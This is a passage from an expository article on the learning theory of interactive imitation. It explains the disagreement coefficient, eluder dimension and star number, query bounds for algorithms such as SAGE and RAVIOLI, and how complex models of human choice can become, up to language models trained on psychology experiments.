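When the rules predict probabilities or other numbers, the coefficient, like the eluder dimension, has to take the size of the differences into account. Let the distance between a function g and the target f be the square root of the average of (g(x) − f(x))² over the distribution. The coefficient is the largest value, over all gaps Δ and distances ρ above chosen minimums, of

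(Δ²/ρ²) · P(some function within distance ρ of f differs from f by more than Δ at x)

or 1 if that is larger. The factor Δ²/ρ² has a simple explanation. By Chebyshev's inequality, a single function within distance ρ of the target differs from it by more than Δ with probability at most ρ²/Δ², so for one function the expression is at most 1. The coefficient measures how much the probability grows because different functions can be far off in different places.

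For weighted sums of d features, the disagreement coefficient is at most d under every distribution. Let Σ be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, where φ(x) is the feature vector, and suppose Σ has an inverse. If a function is within distance ρ of the target, its squared difference from the target at x is at most ρ² · φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average of φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x) is d, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds Δ²/ρ² with probability at most dρ²/Δ². For example, with ten features, if all plausible functions are within distance 0.01 of the target, at most 10 percent of situations have a plausible function that differs from the target by more than 0.1.

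This bound has no factor of log(1/ε), unlike the bound for the eluder dimension of linear functions. The difference from half-spaces is even larger, since their worst coefficient is infinite. A half-space rule keeps only the sign of the weighted sum, so two rules can give opposite answers even if their sums are almost equal. A learner can ignore such small differences if it predicts the manager's probabilities, but not if it must reproduce her yes-or-no answers exactly.

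The same change to the ε-eluder dimension gives the numerical star number. The witness's squared differences must add up to at most ε² over all the other situations, rather than only the earlier ones. Li and colleagues show that the link to threshold patterns fails here under the natural definition. They give a class of N functions with eluder dimension N at a given tolerance, but star number 2 and a longest threshold pattern of length 1.

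### Hypothetical questions and pools of past cases

A learner could also make up a claim and ask the manager what she would do with it, which learning theorists call a membership query. For half-spaces, a learner using membership queries can find a rule with error at most ε from about d · log(1/ε) answers, up to further logarithms in d, whatever the distribution. A learner that may ask only about a pool of real cases can need far more answers. If the pool consists of points on a circle, for instance, it may have to ask about all of them.

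Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, determines when a pool is as good as made-up cases. For half-spaces through the origin, only the direction of each situation's feature vector matters, and two conditions on the directions are enough:

- No boundary through the origin has positive probability.
- Every range of directions, taken together with its mirror image, has positive probability.

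Under these conditions, a pool learner needs on the order of d · (log d)³ · log(d/(εδ)) labels, where δ is the probability of failure. If either condition fails, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some distributions, even with unlimited unlabeled data, while a learner that can make membership queries still needs only about log(1/ε) of them.

Saving labels can require an enormous pool of unlabeled situations. Sharma's method uses a number exponential in d, even for the uniform distribution. With three or more features, for any limit on the pool size set in advance, some distribution that meets both conditions forces the learner to request on the order of 1/ε labels. An imitator therefore has to wait for enough varied cases to come in. The guarantee also allows an error rate of ε, whereas a learner that must never err has to keep asking until no open situations are left.

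When the pool size is fixed in advance, the disagreement coefficient is again decisive, and it depends on how often extreme situations occur. Sharma considers a family of distributions, centered at zero with the same spread in every direction, in which one parameter limits how heavy the tails can be. The value 0 covers the normal distribution, and more negative values allow heavier tails. When the parameter is above −1/(d + 1), the coefficient grows only like log(1/ε), and CAL needs few labels. Between −1/(d + 1) and −1/d, the worst coefficient grows like (1/ε)^((d − 2)/d). At −1/d and below, it grows like 1/ε, the maximum for any class.

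With ten features, the whole change happens between −0.091 and −0.1. Just above this range, making the error target ten times smaller adds a roughly constant amount to the bound on the coefficient. Within the range, it multiplies the worst coefficient by about 6, and below the range, by 10. Two distributions from this family could therefore look nearly identical in a modest sample but differ greatly in how often CAL has to request a label.

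## Querying a noisy expert: guarantees for imitation

CAL is unsuitable for a noisy expert because one unusual answer can eliminate the best rule. Sekhari and colleagues designed a learner called SAGE that tolerates such answers, and proved bounds on both its errors and its queries. SAGE asks only when it can't tell which answer the manager is most likely to give.

### The setting and the margin

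In each round, an opponent picks a situation x, and the learner answers before deciding whether to request a label. With two possible answers, an unknown function f* in the class sets her probabilities:

probability of "yes" = (1 + f*(x))/2

The value f*(x) lies between −1 and 1. Its sign gives her more likely answer, and its absolute value is the margin, the gap between the probabilities of her two answers. If she flags 60 percent of the claims of some kind, f* and the margin are both 0.2 there. With more than two answers, each function scores every answer, a link function turns the scores into probabilities, and the margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities.

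The benchmark is an imitator that knows f* and always gives the more likely answer. Even this imitator matches the manager only 60 percent of the time when the margin is 0.2. The learner's regret is its expected number of mismatches minus the benchmark's. Giving the less likely answer at margin m adds m to the regret, because that answer matches the manager with probability (1 − m)/2 instead of (1 + m)/2.

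Some situations are close calls even for the manager. The bounds account for them with T_ε, the number of rounds in which the margin is at most ε.

### How SAGE decides when to ask

Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, so that f*(x) is the manager's average answer. In round t, SAGE does the following:

1. It takes an estimate f_t from an online regression method, which refits its predictions after every query. The method must guarantee that its total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most some amount R. For a class of N functions, R can be of order ln N.
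2. It collects the plausible functions. These are the functions f in the class for which the sum of (f(x_s) − f_s(x_s))² over all earlier queried rounds s is at most Ψ, where Ψ is of order R + ln(T/δ), T is the number of rounds and δ is the allowed probability of failure.
3. It computes the width w_t, the largest distance between f(x_t) and f_t(x_t) for any plausible f.
4. It answers according to the sign of f_t(x_t), and it queries if |f_t(x_t)| ≤ w_t.

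Suppose the estimate is 0.5, which means the manager flags about 75 percent of such claims. With a width of 0.3, the true value lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so "yes" is her more likely answer and the learner doesn't ask. With a width of 0.6, the true value could be as low as −0.1, so the learner asks.

This reasoning requires the target f* to be plausible. Averaged over the manager's random answers, the squared error of f_s exceeds that of f* by exactly (f_s(x_s) − f*(x_s))². The regression guarantee limits the total excess, so with probability at least 1 − δ the target stays plausible in every round, and so |f*(x_t) − f_t(x_t)| ≤ w_t.

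Under this rule, the learner asks more questions when the manager is less consistent. If she flags a recurring kind of claim 95 percent of the time, the learner can stop asking about it once the width falls below about 0.9. If she flags it 51 percent of the time, the width has to fall below about 0.02, which takes roughly 2,000 times as many answers. If she flags it exactly half the time, f* is 0, so |f_t(x_t)| can't exceed the width and the learner asks every time.

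### The bounds and their proof

Let e be the eluder dimension at a tolerance proportional to ε. Up to constants and logarithms, Sekhari and colleagues prove that with high probability

regret ≤ ε · T_ε + R/ε

queries ≤ T_ε + R · e/ε²

Both bounds hold for every ε, so the learner doesn't need to know the manager's margins.

The proof for two answers first shows that the learner adds no regret in rounds when it doesn't ask. In those rounds, |f_t(x_t)| > w_t and f*(x_t) is within w_t of f_t(x_t). So f*(x_t) has the same sign as f_t(x_t), and the learner gives the manager's more likely answer.

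In a queried round with margin at most ε, a wrong answer adds at most ε to the regret, so these rounds add at most ε · T_ε in total. In a queried round with a larger margin, a wrong answer means that f_t(x_t) and f*(x_t) have opposite signs, so they differ by at least the margin, which is more than ε. The round therefore adds at most (f_t(x_t) − f*(x_t))²/ε. Since the squared differences sum to at most Ψ, these rounds add at most Ψ/ε in total.

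To count the queries, the proof splits them into three groups:

- Low margin. At most T_ε queries fall in rounds with margin at most ε.
- Larger margin and width at most ε/3. There are no such queries. A query requires |f_t(x_t)| ≤ w_t, so the margin would be at most |f_t(x_t)| + w_t ≤ 2ε/3.
- Larger margin and width above ε/3. Some plausible f differs from f_t by more than ε/3 on the situation, so f* differs by more than ε/6 from either f_t or f. It can differ that much from f_t in at most 36Ψ/ε² queried rounds, because each adds more than ε²/36 to a sum that can't exceed Ψ. For f, note that the total squared distance between f and f* on the earlier queries is at most 4Ψ. The counting lemma with a fixed target then allows at most (144Ψ/ε² + 1) · e(ε/6) such rounds.

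The eluder dimension appears only in the last step, so a class with a large eluder dimension can make the learner query very often without causing more errors.

### The bounds in numbers

Take a class of a million functions with eluder dimension 50, and suppose every margin is just above 0.2. Then T_0.2 is 0, and R is about ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8. Before hidden constants and logarithms, the bounds are

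regret: 13.8/0.2 ≈ 69

queries: 13.8 · 50/0.04 ≈ 17,000

Halving the margin quadruples the number of queries. Squaring the size of the class, from a million functions to a trillion, only doubles the number of queries, provided the eluder dimension stays the same. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

The hidden constants are large. With the constants from the published proof, a billion rounds and a 5 percent chance of failure, the bound is several hundred million queries. The formula therefore shows how the number of queries scales, but it is far too loose to predict how often the program would query a real office.

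Deferring to the manager instead of requesting labels would not bring the learner closer to her most likely answers. At a margin of 0.2, she gives her less likely answer 40 percent of the time, so if the learner passed all 17,000 cases to her, about 6,900 decisions would go against her usual choice. The learner's own answers would be wrong in at most about 13.8/0.04 ≈ 345 rounds, again ignoring constants.

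Sometimes the manager only tells the learner whether its answer matched hers. This always reveals her answer when there are two possible answers, but not when there are more, and the margin-dependent regret bound of Sekhari and colleagues then also contains the eluder dimension. The regret bound no longer contains the dimension if the learner may test a second, randomly chosen answer in the same round without that answer counting. Both bounds then grow in proportion to the number of possible answers.

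### A lower bound from the star number

Suppose the manager flags 40 percent of each supplier's claims, except that there may be one supplier for whom the rate is 60 percent. The margin is 0.2 everywhere. The learner needs on the order of 1/0.2² answers about a supplier to tell the two rates apart, and it learns almost nothing about one supplier from answers about another, so with s suppliers it needs on the order of s/0.2² queries.

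Sekhari and colleagues extend this argument to any class with a suitable star set. The target must have a margin above ζ on all s situations in the set. Each witness must reverse the more likely answer on its own situation, with a margin of at least ζ/2, and stay very close to the target on the rest. If a learner's expected regret over T rounds is at most ζT/(64s) on every problem with margin ζ/2, then it must make on the order of s/ζ² queries on some problem with margin ζ. (The published theorem has 64 where its proof requires 1/64.) With 1,000 suppliers and a million rounds, for example, a learner that makes fewer than about 1,000 queries can have regret of order 1,000, because it may never discover the exceptional supplier and then errs every time that supplier's claims come up.

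The upper bound depends on the eluder dimension, while the lower bound depends on the star number, and the upper bound also contains an extra factor R. The eluder dimension can be much larger than the star number. For example, thresholds on 1,000 points have star number 2 and eluder dimension 1,000. When an opponent picks the situations, the star number cannot simply replace the eluder dimension, as the argument with repeated situations showed for deterministic learners with a fixed allowance of mistakes. How the factor R and the noise combine with the eluder dimension remains open.

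### Random situations

If the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a variant of SAGE has the same regret bound, and its query bound depends on the disagreement coefficient θ instead of the eluder dimension.

The variant divides the rounds into epochs of doubling length and updates the set of plausible functions it uses to decide when to ask only at the start of each epoch. Within an epoch, whether the learner asks therefore depends only on the current situation. In the original method, every new answer can change the next decision to ask, so the queried situations are not independent draws, and a quantity defined by probabilities can't bound their number.

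Suppose the manager follows an unknown threshold on 1,000 claim sizes but gives the opposite answer 10 percent of the time, so the margin is 0.8. Then R is about ln 1,001 ≈ 6.9. Ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from 6.9 · 1,000/0.64 ≈ 10,800 queries to 6.9 · 2/0.64 ≈ 22.

Real margins probably vary from case to case. Suppose that for every ε, a share ε of situations has a margin of at most ε, so that only 1 percent of cases are closer than 50.5 to 49.5. The best choice of ε then gives a number of queries of order

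(R · θ)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

With R = 13.8 and θ = 50, that is about 9 percent of a million rounds or 0.9 percent of a billion. The learner never stops asking, because there are always closer decisions to resolve, but the share of rounds in which it asks keeps shrinking.

### Sequences of actions

SAGE treats each round separately, but a driver's choice of lane affects what she sees next. Sekhari and colleagues therefore extend the method to episodes of H steps with an algorithm called RAVIOLI, which runs a separate copy of SAGE for each step, each with its own class and estimate. At each step, the learner takes its own action, moves to the next situation, and may ask the expert what she would have done.

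The benchmark is again the rule that always takes the expert's most likely action. What matters is whose route the margin condition applies to. A human driver is usually confident in the situations that her own driving leads to, but she may have no clear preference in a skid that only a clumsy learner would get into. RAVIOLI requires large margins only on the route that the benchmark rule would take. Let T_{ε,h} be the number of episodes in which that route has a margin of at most ε at step h. With R_h and e_h for the class at step h, the bounds are, again up to constants and logarithms,

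regret ≤ H · Σ T_{ε,h} + (H/ε²) · Σ R_h

queries ≤ H · Σ T_{ε,h} + (H/ε²) · Σ R_h · e_h

where the sums run over the H steps and regret now means lost reward, with at most 1 per step.

The proof focuses on the first step in an episode where the learner departs from the benchmark rule. Until then, both have visited the same situations. If the margin at that step is at most ε, T_{ε,h} already counts the situation, because the benchmark visits it too. If the margin is larger, the learner must have asked there, since it is never wrong when it doesn't ask, and the squared-error argument limits how often this can happen. A departure can make the rest of the episode worse, so each one may add up to a multiple of H to the regret, however small the margin. This is why the regret bound contains 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

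The same idea bounds the number of queries. Until its first query in an episode, the learner follows the benchmark's route exactly. If that query falls on a close call, the close call is therefore on the benchmark's route, and the proof attributes up to H queries to it.

The factors of H make the bound much larger. If each of 100 steps has a class of a million functions, a margin of 0.2 and an eluder dimension of 50, as in the example above, the bound grows from 17,000 queries to about 170 million, ignoring constants.

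### Why demonstrations alone can fail

A learner that only watches a noisy expert can need exponentially more data than one that can query the expert. Suppose a road forks 50 times and one destination is better than all the others. At each fork on the way there, the expert driver takes the correct road with probability 3/4. Once she leaves that route, her choices give no information about where it is.

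The learner can learn about the last fork from a recorded trip only if the driver took the right road at all 49 earlier forks, which happens about once in 1.3 million trips. A learner that can ask questions drives as far as it knows the way and asks at the next fork. By following the majority of 56 answers at each fork, it finds the whole route with probability above 95 percent after 2,800 queries. Sekhari and colleagues state that the number of demonstrations grows like 2^H, but their argument supports only slower, though still exponential, growth of (4/3)^H.

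The gap depends on the benchmark. The driver herself almost never reaches the best destination, so an imitator could easily match her average performance. For that goal, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) cites lower bounds by Foster and colleagues that are not exponential in H. To come within ε of the expert's expected reward, a learner needs at least on the order of H/ε demonstrations from a deterministic expert, or 1/ε² from a stochastic one.

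### The cart-pole experiments

Sekhari and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm on the cart-pole problem, a standard simulation in which a learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The learner observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The learner earns 1 point per step, up to 500 per episode.

The experiments used one, two, three or five experts. Under an optimal controller, the cart never moved more than 2 units from the center. The researchers divided this range into one zone per expert. Each expert copied the optimal controller in its own zone and pushed at random everywhere else, so its margin was 1 inside the zone and 0 outside. With several experts, none could balance the pole alone, but together they covered the whole range. The learner followed the expert it estimated to be most confident.

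With one expert, the researchers compared the selective learner with DAgger, a 2011 method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in which the learner acts and the expert labels every situation it reaches. The selective learner took more episodes to reach top performance but made far fewer queries. For a given number of queries, it outperformed a learner that asked at every step and received the same noisy answers, whatever the number of experts. With one expert, it also outperformed a learner that asked at every step and always received the optimal action.

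The experiments also included a variant of MAMBA, a method that tries each expert on copies of the simulation and follows the one that gets the highest reward. MAMBA has access to the rewards, which the selective learner doesn't, but it failed to solve the task with two or more experts because it relied on one expert at a time.

To find the width, the theory requires the plausible function farthest from the current estimate, which is generally intractable to compute for neural networks. The tested program instead trained a second network to move away from the estimate on the current situation, with a penalty for moving away on situations it had already queried. It started each search from the previous network and stopped when progress slowed. The researchers set the penalty weight to 50 for up to three experts and to 200 for five. A weight of 1 mostly gave poor results, while larger weights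 performed similarly to one another.

A search of this kind can miss the farthest function, which makes the computed width too small. The learner may then skip a query it needed, so the proof that unqueried answers are right no longer applies. The networks also had only a single hidden layer of four neurons.

### The most likely answer and the full range of behavior

SAGE and RAVIOLI learn the expert's most likely action, but not how often she chooses the others. If the manager flags 60 percent of a certain kind of claim, SAGE ends up flagging all of them, including the 40 percent she would pass.

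That is an improvement if the variation comes from haste or fatigue, as with the driver who misses one turn in four, but a loss if it has a purpose, as when an auditor picks claims at random so that nobody can predict which ones she will check. To imitate her, a learner has to know how likely she is to flag each claim. Even if she flags a claim 95 percent of the time, the learner has to keep asking about it until all plausible functions give nearly the same probability, which is the stricter test used with the counting lemma.

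### Later work on interactive imitation

Whether interaction helps at all depends partly on how one counts its cost. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, start from a result of Foster and colleagues that, when the expert is deterministic and belongs to the class, no interactive method can generally beat plain imitation of demonstrations if each full trajectory counts as one unit. They count labeled situations instead. Their method, STAGGER, runs its current policy, picks one situation at random from the run and asks for the expert's action there. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. For a class of B rules and n labels, the loss compared with the expert is at most

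μH · (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ))/n

With a million rules, 1,000 steps, μ = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 20,000 labels keep the loss below 1 point out of 1,000. Ignoring constant factors, the corresponding guarantee for plain imitation requires about 14,000 complete demonstrations, or 14 million labeled situations. The difference was smaller in four simulated robot tasks. On several of them, STAGGER matched or surpassed plain imitation with half as many labels.

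Li and Zhang's guarantee requires a deterministic expert whose rule belongs to the class. Li shows in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that if the expert's rule lies outside the class, even an expert who reveals the long-run value of any action gives the learner no statistical advantage in general.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, replace this condition with one that can be weaker. Their algorithm, OVI, needs a class that contains the expert's value function (the expected total reward of taking an action and then following the expert), but the class need not contain the expert's rule. They prove that no method using only demonstrations can imitate the expert efficiently under this condition without further assumptions. In simulations with learner networks smaller than the expert's, OVI earned more reward than DAgger, and its advantage was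 greatest for the smallest networks. But for a task with ten steps, two actions, a million candidate value functions and a total reward between 0 and 1, OVI's guarantee requires about 12 billion queries, ignoring constant factors, to come within 0.1 of the expert.

STAGGER and OVI query the expert to train a policy, but neither checks in each new situation whether the policy's uncertainty is low enough for it to act without the expert. Their bounds therefore don't limit how often a deployed imitator would have to ask for help. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also uses an eluder-type dimension, but to bound how much the learner must practice in its environment.

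Robotics researchers have developed many practical rules for deciding when to ask. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces CRSAIL and compares it with three other methods on a simulated double pendulum. The table gives the average number of queries for learners that started with 1,000 expert examples and then trained for 15,000 steps.

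| Method | When it asks | Queries to reach expert level | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | at every step | 1,903 | 15,545 |
| EnsembleDAgger | when several trained networks disagree | 1,161 | 1,960 |
| ThriftyDAgger | when networks disagree or success looks unlikely | 175 | 1,843 |
| CRSAIL | when a test based on conformal prediction calls for it | 164 | 254 |

All four methods reached expert level in every run. CRSAIL and ThriftyDAgger needed about the same number of queries to reach that level, allowing for variation between runs, but CRSAIL queried the expert far less often afterwards. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to calibrate a cut-off. *TubeDAgger* (2025) determines when the expert should step in by calculating which states the system could reach, without measuring the learner's uncertainty.

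*Physical AI* (2026) points out that DAgger's error bounds depend on assumptions about the training method and the errors it can achieve, and don't guarantee performance from a finite amount of data.

A learner can also consider whether the expert's answer would help. SAGE keeps asking about close calls, even though the manager's answer there is little better than chance. *When and What to Teach* (2026) describes programs that carry out tasks on websites and can ask a teacher for a demonstration. They use past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher could solve the current problem, and consider this when deciding whether to ask.

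## How large the measures become for models of human behavior

CAL and SAGE both need a class that contains the rule behind the human's answers. The class of single thresholds on claim size is small, but few managers follow a single threshold. Suppose the manager has a separate threshold for each of 50 kinds of expense, such as meals, taxis and hotels, and each kind has 1,000 possible claim sizes. An answer about taxis gives no information about the threshold for hotels, so each measure is summed over the 50 kinds, which gives an eluder dimension of 50,000 and a star number of 100.

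Now suppose she gets stricter after letting several claims pass, and the learner does not know how. If each threshold may depend in any way on her last ten decisions, it has 1,024 versions, and the eluder dimension rises to about 51 million. If her answers also vary from day to day, the class must contain her true probability of a "yes" in every situation.

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed many classes of models of human choice. They range from models with a handful of parameters to language models with billions.

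### Theories of choice under uncertainty

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, calculated the VC dimension of three economic theories. A subject answers questions, each a choice between two prospects. A prospect pays a stated sum in each possible state of the world, such as rain or sunshine. Basu and Echenique imagine a theorist who picks the questions and a journal editor who suspects her of picking questions that can't refute her theory. The VC dimension is the largest number of questions she can pick such that every possible set of answers fits the theory.

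In the first theory, expected utility, the subject has a probability for each state and picks the prospect with the higher expected payment. Basu and Echenique assume that she is neutral to risk. If her attitude to risk were unknown, the VC dimension would be higher. The VC dimension grows linearly with the number of states, and with ten states, 11 questions are enough to satisfy the editor.

Real people often violate this theory. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. A class that includes such people must be larger, and the other two theories provide one.

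In Choquet expected utility, the subject gives each event a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights need not add up as probabilities do. She only has to give an event at least as much weight as any event it contains. Suppose there are ten states, and each question offers her either 50 cents for sure or a dollar if one of five named states occurs. There are 252 ways to name five states out of ten, and none of these events contains another. She can therefore set each weight above or below one half independently, so every combination of 252 answers fits the theory. Basu and Echenique put the required sample at more than 250 questions for ten states and more than 180,000 for 20.

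In max–min expected utility, the subject has a set of probability distributions in mind and judges a prospect by its worst expected payment among them. With three or more states, the model's VC dimension is infinite. When there are three states, each distribution is a point in a triangle, and any number of points can be placed on a circle inside it. For each point, a straight line separates it from the other points and the center, and some prospect has a negative expected payment on that point's side of the line and a positive one on the other side. If the subject's set consists of the center and some of the points, she turns down exactly the prospects that belong to those points. Her set may include any selection of the points, so any combination of answers is possible.

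### Why a small VC dimension does not limit queries

The same circle shows that expected utility, despite its small VC dimension, is a hard class for a learner that is not allowed to make mistakes. Suppose the subject's own probabilities lie at the center, so she accepts every prospect in the drawing. Someone whose probabilities lie at one of the points on the circle would reject that point's prospect and accept all the others. The prospects therefore form a star set, and because the circle can hold any number of points, both the star number and the eluder dimension are infinite.

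With two states, the class reduces to thresholds. A subject who thinks rain has probability p prefers a bet that pays a dollar if it rains to a sure c dollars exactly when p is greater than c. The star number is 2, but an opponent can keep offering values of c ever closer to p.

Theories of patience have the same problem. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) considers subjects who choose between streams of payments on T dates and care less about later payments. The VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1 for the most general model of discounting, and grows only like log T for the more structured ones. But the choice between c dollars today and one dollar next year again depends on whether c exceeds a threshold, so the eluder dimension is infinite even for a model with one parameter. Hanneke's theorem on infinite classes gives the same result for every theory that allows infinitely many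 patterns of yes-or-no choices.

Rounding the probabilities makes the class finite, but it is still large. If the subject's probabilities for ten states are whole percentages, there are about 4.3 trillion possible distributions, and the eluder dimension is between 42 and 4.3 trillion.

If the subject states exactly what each prospect is worth to her, instead of choosing between two, the learner faces nine queries rather than infinitely many, even though the theory of how she decides is the same. Her valuation is a sum of the payments, weighted by her probabilities. Since the ten probabilities add up to 1, nine well-chosen valuations determine them all, and the eluder dimension is 9.

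### Preferences between pairs of options

People's choices between two chatbot answers are noisy, so a model of their behavior has to predict probabilities. The simplest models score each option with a weighted sum of its features and compute the probability from the difference between the two scores. These models can't represent a person who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* uses a model that can. Every pair of features i and j has a weight θᵢⱼ, which measures how strongly feature i in one option beats feature j in the other, with θⱼᵢ = −θᵢⱼ. If φ and φ′ are the feature vectors of the two options, then

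probability that the person prefers the first = μ(φᵀΘφ′)

where Θ is the table of weights and μ is a link function. With d features, the table has d(d − 1)/2 free entries.

The paper proves an upper bound of order d² · log(1/ε) on the eluder dimension, and a lower bound of the same order when the link is a straight line. The lower bound uses a person who is indifferent between all options, so every entry of Θ is 0. A witness for features i and j is a person who is indifferent except that she prefers feature i to feature j. Her answers differ from the indifferent person's when one option has only feature i and the other has only feature j, but not when the options have any other two features. The learner must therefore check each pair of features separately, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 features.

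The tolerance multiplies the number of comparisons further, because the opponent can present each one several times, first with options that have the two features only faintly and then with stronger versions. Faint options reveal only strong preferences, so each stronger version tests for a weaker preference. With 100 features, a tolerance of 0.01 and probabilities that may range from 0 to 1, the opponent can use three strengths, which makes 14,850 comparisons. The paper's upper bound is about 590,000. For a model with scores and a straight-line link, the bound for linear functions is below 5,000.

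The eluder dimension is still of order d² when a few underlying contrasts explain most of a person's preferences. The table Θ then has a low rank, 2r, and about d · r numbers describe it, but the argument for d² still applies because each of its witnesses has rank 2, the lowest that a nonzero table of this kind can have. Even if a single contrast explains everything, the learner doesn't know which one, and an opponent can make it check them all. The same paper gives a method that benefits from low rank, but its guarantee limits the total loss from poor choices, which is a weaker aim than predicting every comparison. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can explore options whose features cover all directions.

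### A single ReLU unit

A neural network consists of many simple units. The most common kind, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x) = max(0, θ · x + b)

Suppose each situation x is a vector of d features with length at most 1, and the squared weights and the squared constant add up to at most R². Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of this class at tolerance ε is at least

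(R/4ε)^(d/2)

for every ε below R/4. Their proof for R = 2 is short:

1. Let the target be the function that is 0 everywhere.
2. Choose a set of directions, which are vectors of length 1, so that any two have an inner product of at most 1 − ε.
3. For each direction u in the set, take the unit h(x) = max(0, u · x − (1 − ε)) as its witness. Its output at u is 1 − (1 − ε) = ε. At every other direction v in the set, u · v is at most 1 − ε, so the output is 0. (The definition requires an output above ε, and the limit R = 2 leaves room to scale the witness up a little.)
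4. The directions therefore form a star set, and it remains to count how many fit. Two directions at distance δ have inner product 1 − δ²/2, so a distance of √(2ε) is enough. About (1/δ)ᵈ points at distance δ fit in d dimensions, which gives (1/2ε)^(d/2).

With 20 features, R = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.77 million. The counting step uses a bound for points in a solid ball, but slightly fewer points fit on the ball's surface when ε is very small. The figure still holds at these values, since a direct estimate from the area of a spherical cap gives about 70 million directions. As Li and colleagues note, Dong, Yang and Ma independently proved the same kind of bound in 2021.

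Each witness detects one narrow profile. In the expense office, it would be a manager who approves everything except claims with one particular combination of size, date, supplier and so on. A unit with 21 adjustable numbers can therefore express the class of single exceptions, now with millions of possible exceptions instead of 1,000. A larger ReLU network also includes these rules if it can switch off its other units and pass one unit's output through.

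The measure is large because the ReLU is flat for negative sums, which lets a unit output zero for every profile but one. If the unit also let negative sums through, it would be a linear function, which can't do this, and the bound would be below 1,000 at the same settings.

| Class | Adjustable numbers | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with 10 states, exact valuations | 9 | 9 |
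| Expected utility with 10 states, choices | 9 | infinite |
| Bilinear preferences with 100 features, ε = 0.01 | 4,950 | 14,850 to about 590,000 |
| One ReLU unit with 20 features, ε = 0.1 | 21 | more than 9.7 million |

These results mostly support Arbital's warning about classes beyond small finite sets and linear predictors. The parities are an exception. Linear predictors also include polynomials of limited degree, which, as Li and colleagues point out, are linear functions of products of the features. With 20 features and products of up to three of them, a model has 1,771 terms, so it can represent many interactions while its eluder dimension stays in the thousands, up to a logarithmic factor. People often make exceptions, but the models in these favorable cases can't represent an exception in one place while leaving everything else unchanged.

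### Language models trained on human choices

How rich a class must be to predict people well is partly an empirical question. *Centaur* (2024) describes a model of the same name that predicts human choices in any experiment that words can describe. Its developers took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments, written out as text. Centaur predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than existing cognitive models. It also generalized to new cover stories, changes to the structure of tasks, and entirely new domains.

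In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) asked whether a model needs to be that large. They trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on the same data. Size hardly mattered when the models predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet measured average log loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the participant's choice. Training on human choices lowered the loss of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, and a trained model more than 20 times as large did only 0.019 better. With a suitable training set-up, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur, which scored 0.524.

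That score also shows how noisy the choices are. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect predictor would have the same loss if people gave the more common answer about 78 percent of the time. Oh and Gobet suggest that such models estimate a "noise ceiling", the best prediction possible given the randomness in people's answers. They add that the limit could also come from the training method. If so, even a well-trained model may be missing part of the true rule, and its success doesn't show that the problem is realizable.

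Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments that weren't in the training data. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely had losses within 0.028 of each other on familiar experiments, but their losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on the new ones. The largest model in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one, although all fourteen had beaten it on familiar experiments. This is a reason to use a large model for an imitator that meets unfamiliar situations, which also makes the class larger.

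Critics doubt that such models respond to the situations at all. According to Oh and Gobet, two groups of researchers reported in 2025 that Centaur keeps most of its accuracy when its input contains only the participant's earlier choices or lacks the task instructions. Each group tested Centaur on four experiments. A model that only continues a pattern of earlier choices would poorly predict what a person does in a new situation.

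Oh and Gobet tested this explanation on their own models. They kept each trial's wording but replaced the specific stimuli and feedback with placeholders. The models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so earlier choices alone can't explain their accuracy. Shuffling the trials made no difference in a task where they were independent, but it did where earlier responses determined what came next. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a different objection, that judging such a model requires a careful look at its training data. That concern is hard to dismiss for an imitator, because good predictions in experiments that resemble the training data don't show how well the model would do elsewhere.

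### Counting the rules in a large model

Suppose a model of this kind can represent 2 to the power of a billion different yes-or-no rules. Its eluder dimension is then at least a billion, by the lower bound from the size of the class. For some target and some order of situations, a learner that is not allowed to make mistakes would need a billion queries. Answering one every second, day and night, would take a person almost 32 years.

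If the rules predict probabilities, Hanneke's bound for numerical classes gives a smaller figure. If covering the class to within 0.3 takes at least 2 to the power of a billion functions, the eluder dimension at tolerance 0.1 is at least 52 million.

It is tempting to read the number of rules off the number of parameters. With 0.6 billion parameters of 16 bits each, a model has 2 to the power of 9.6 billion possible settings. But this is only an upper limit on the number of rules, and the lower bound on the eluder dimension needs rules that actually differ. Many settings give the same rule:

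- Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes nothing. A layer of 1,000 units has so many equivalent orderings that their number has 2,568 digits.
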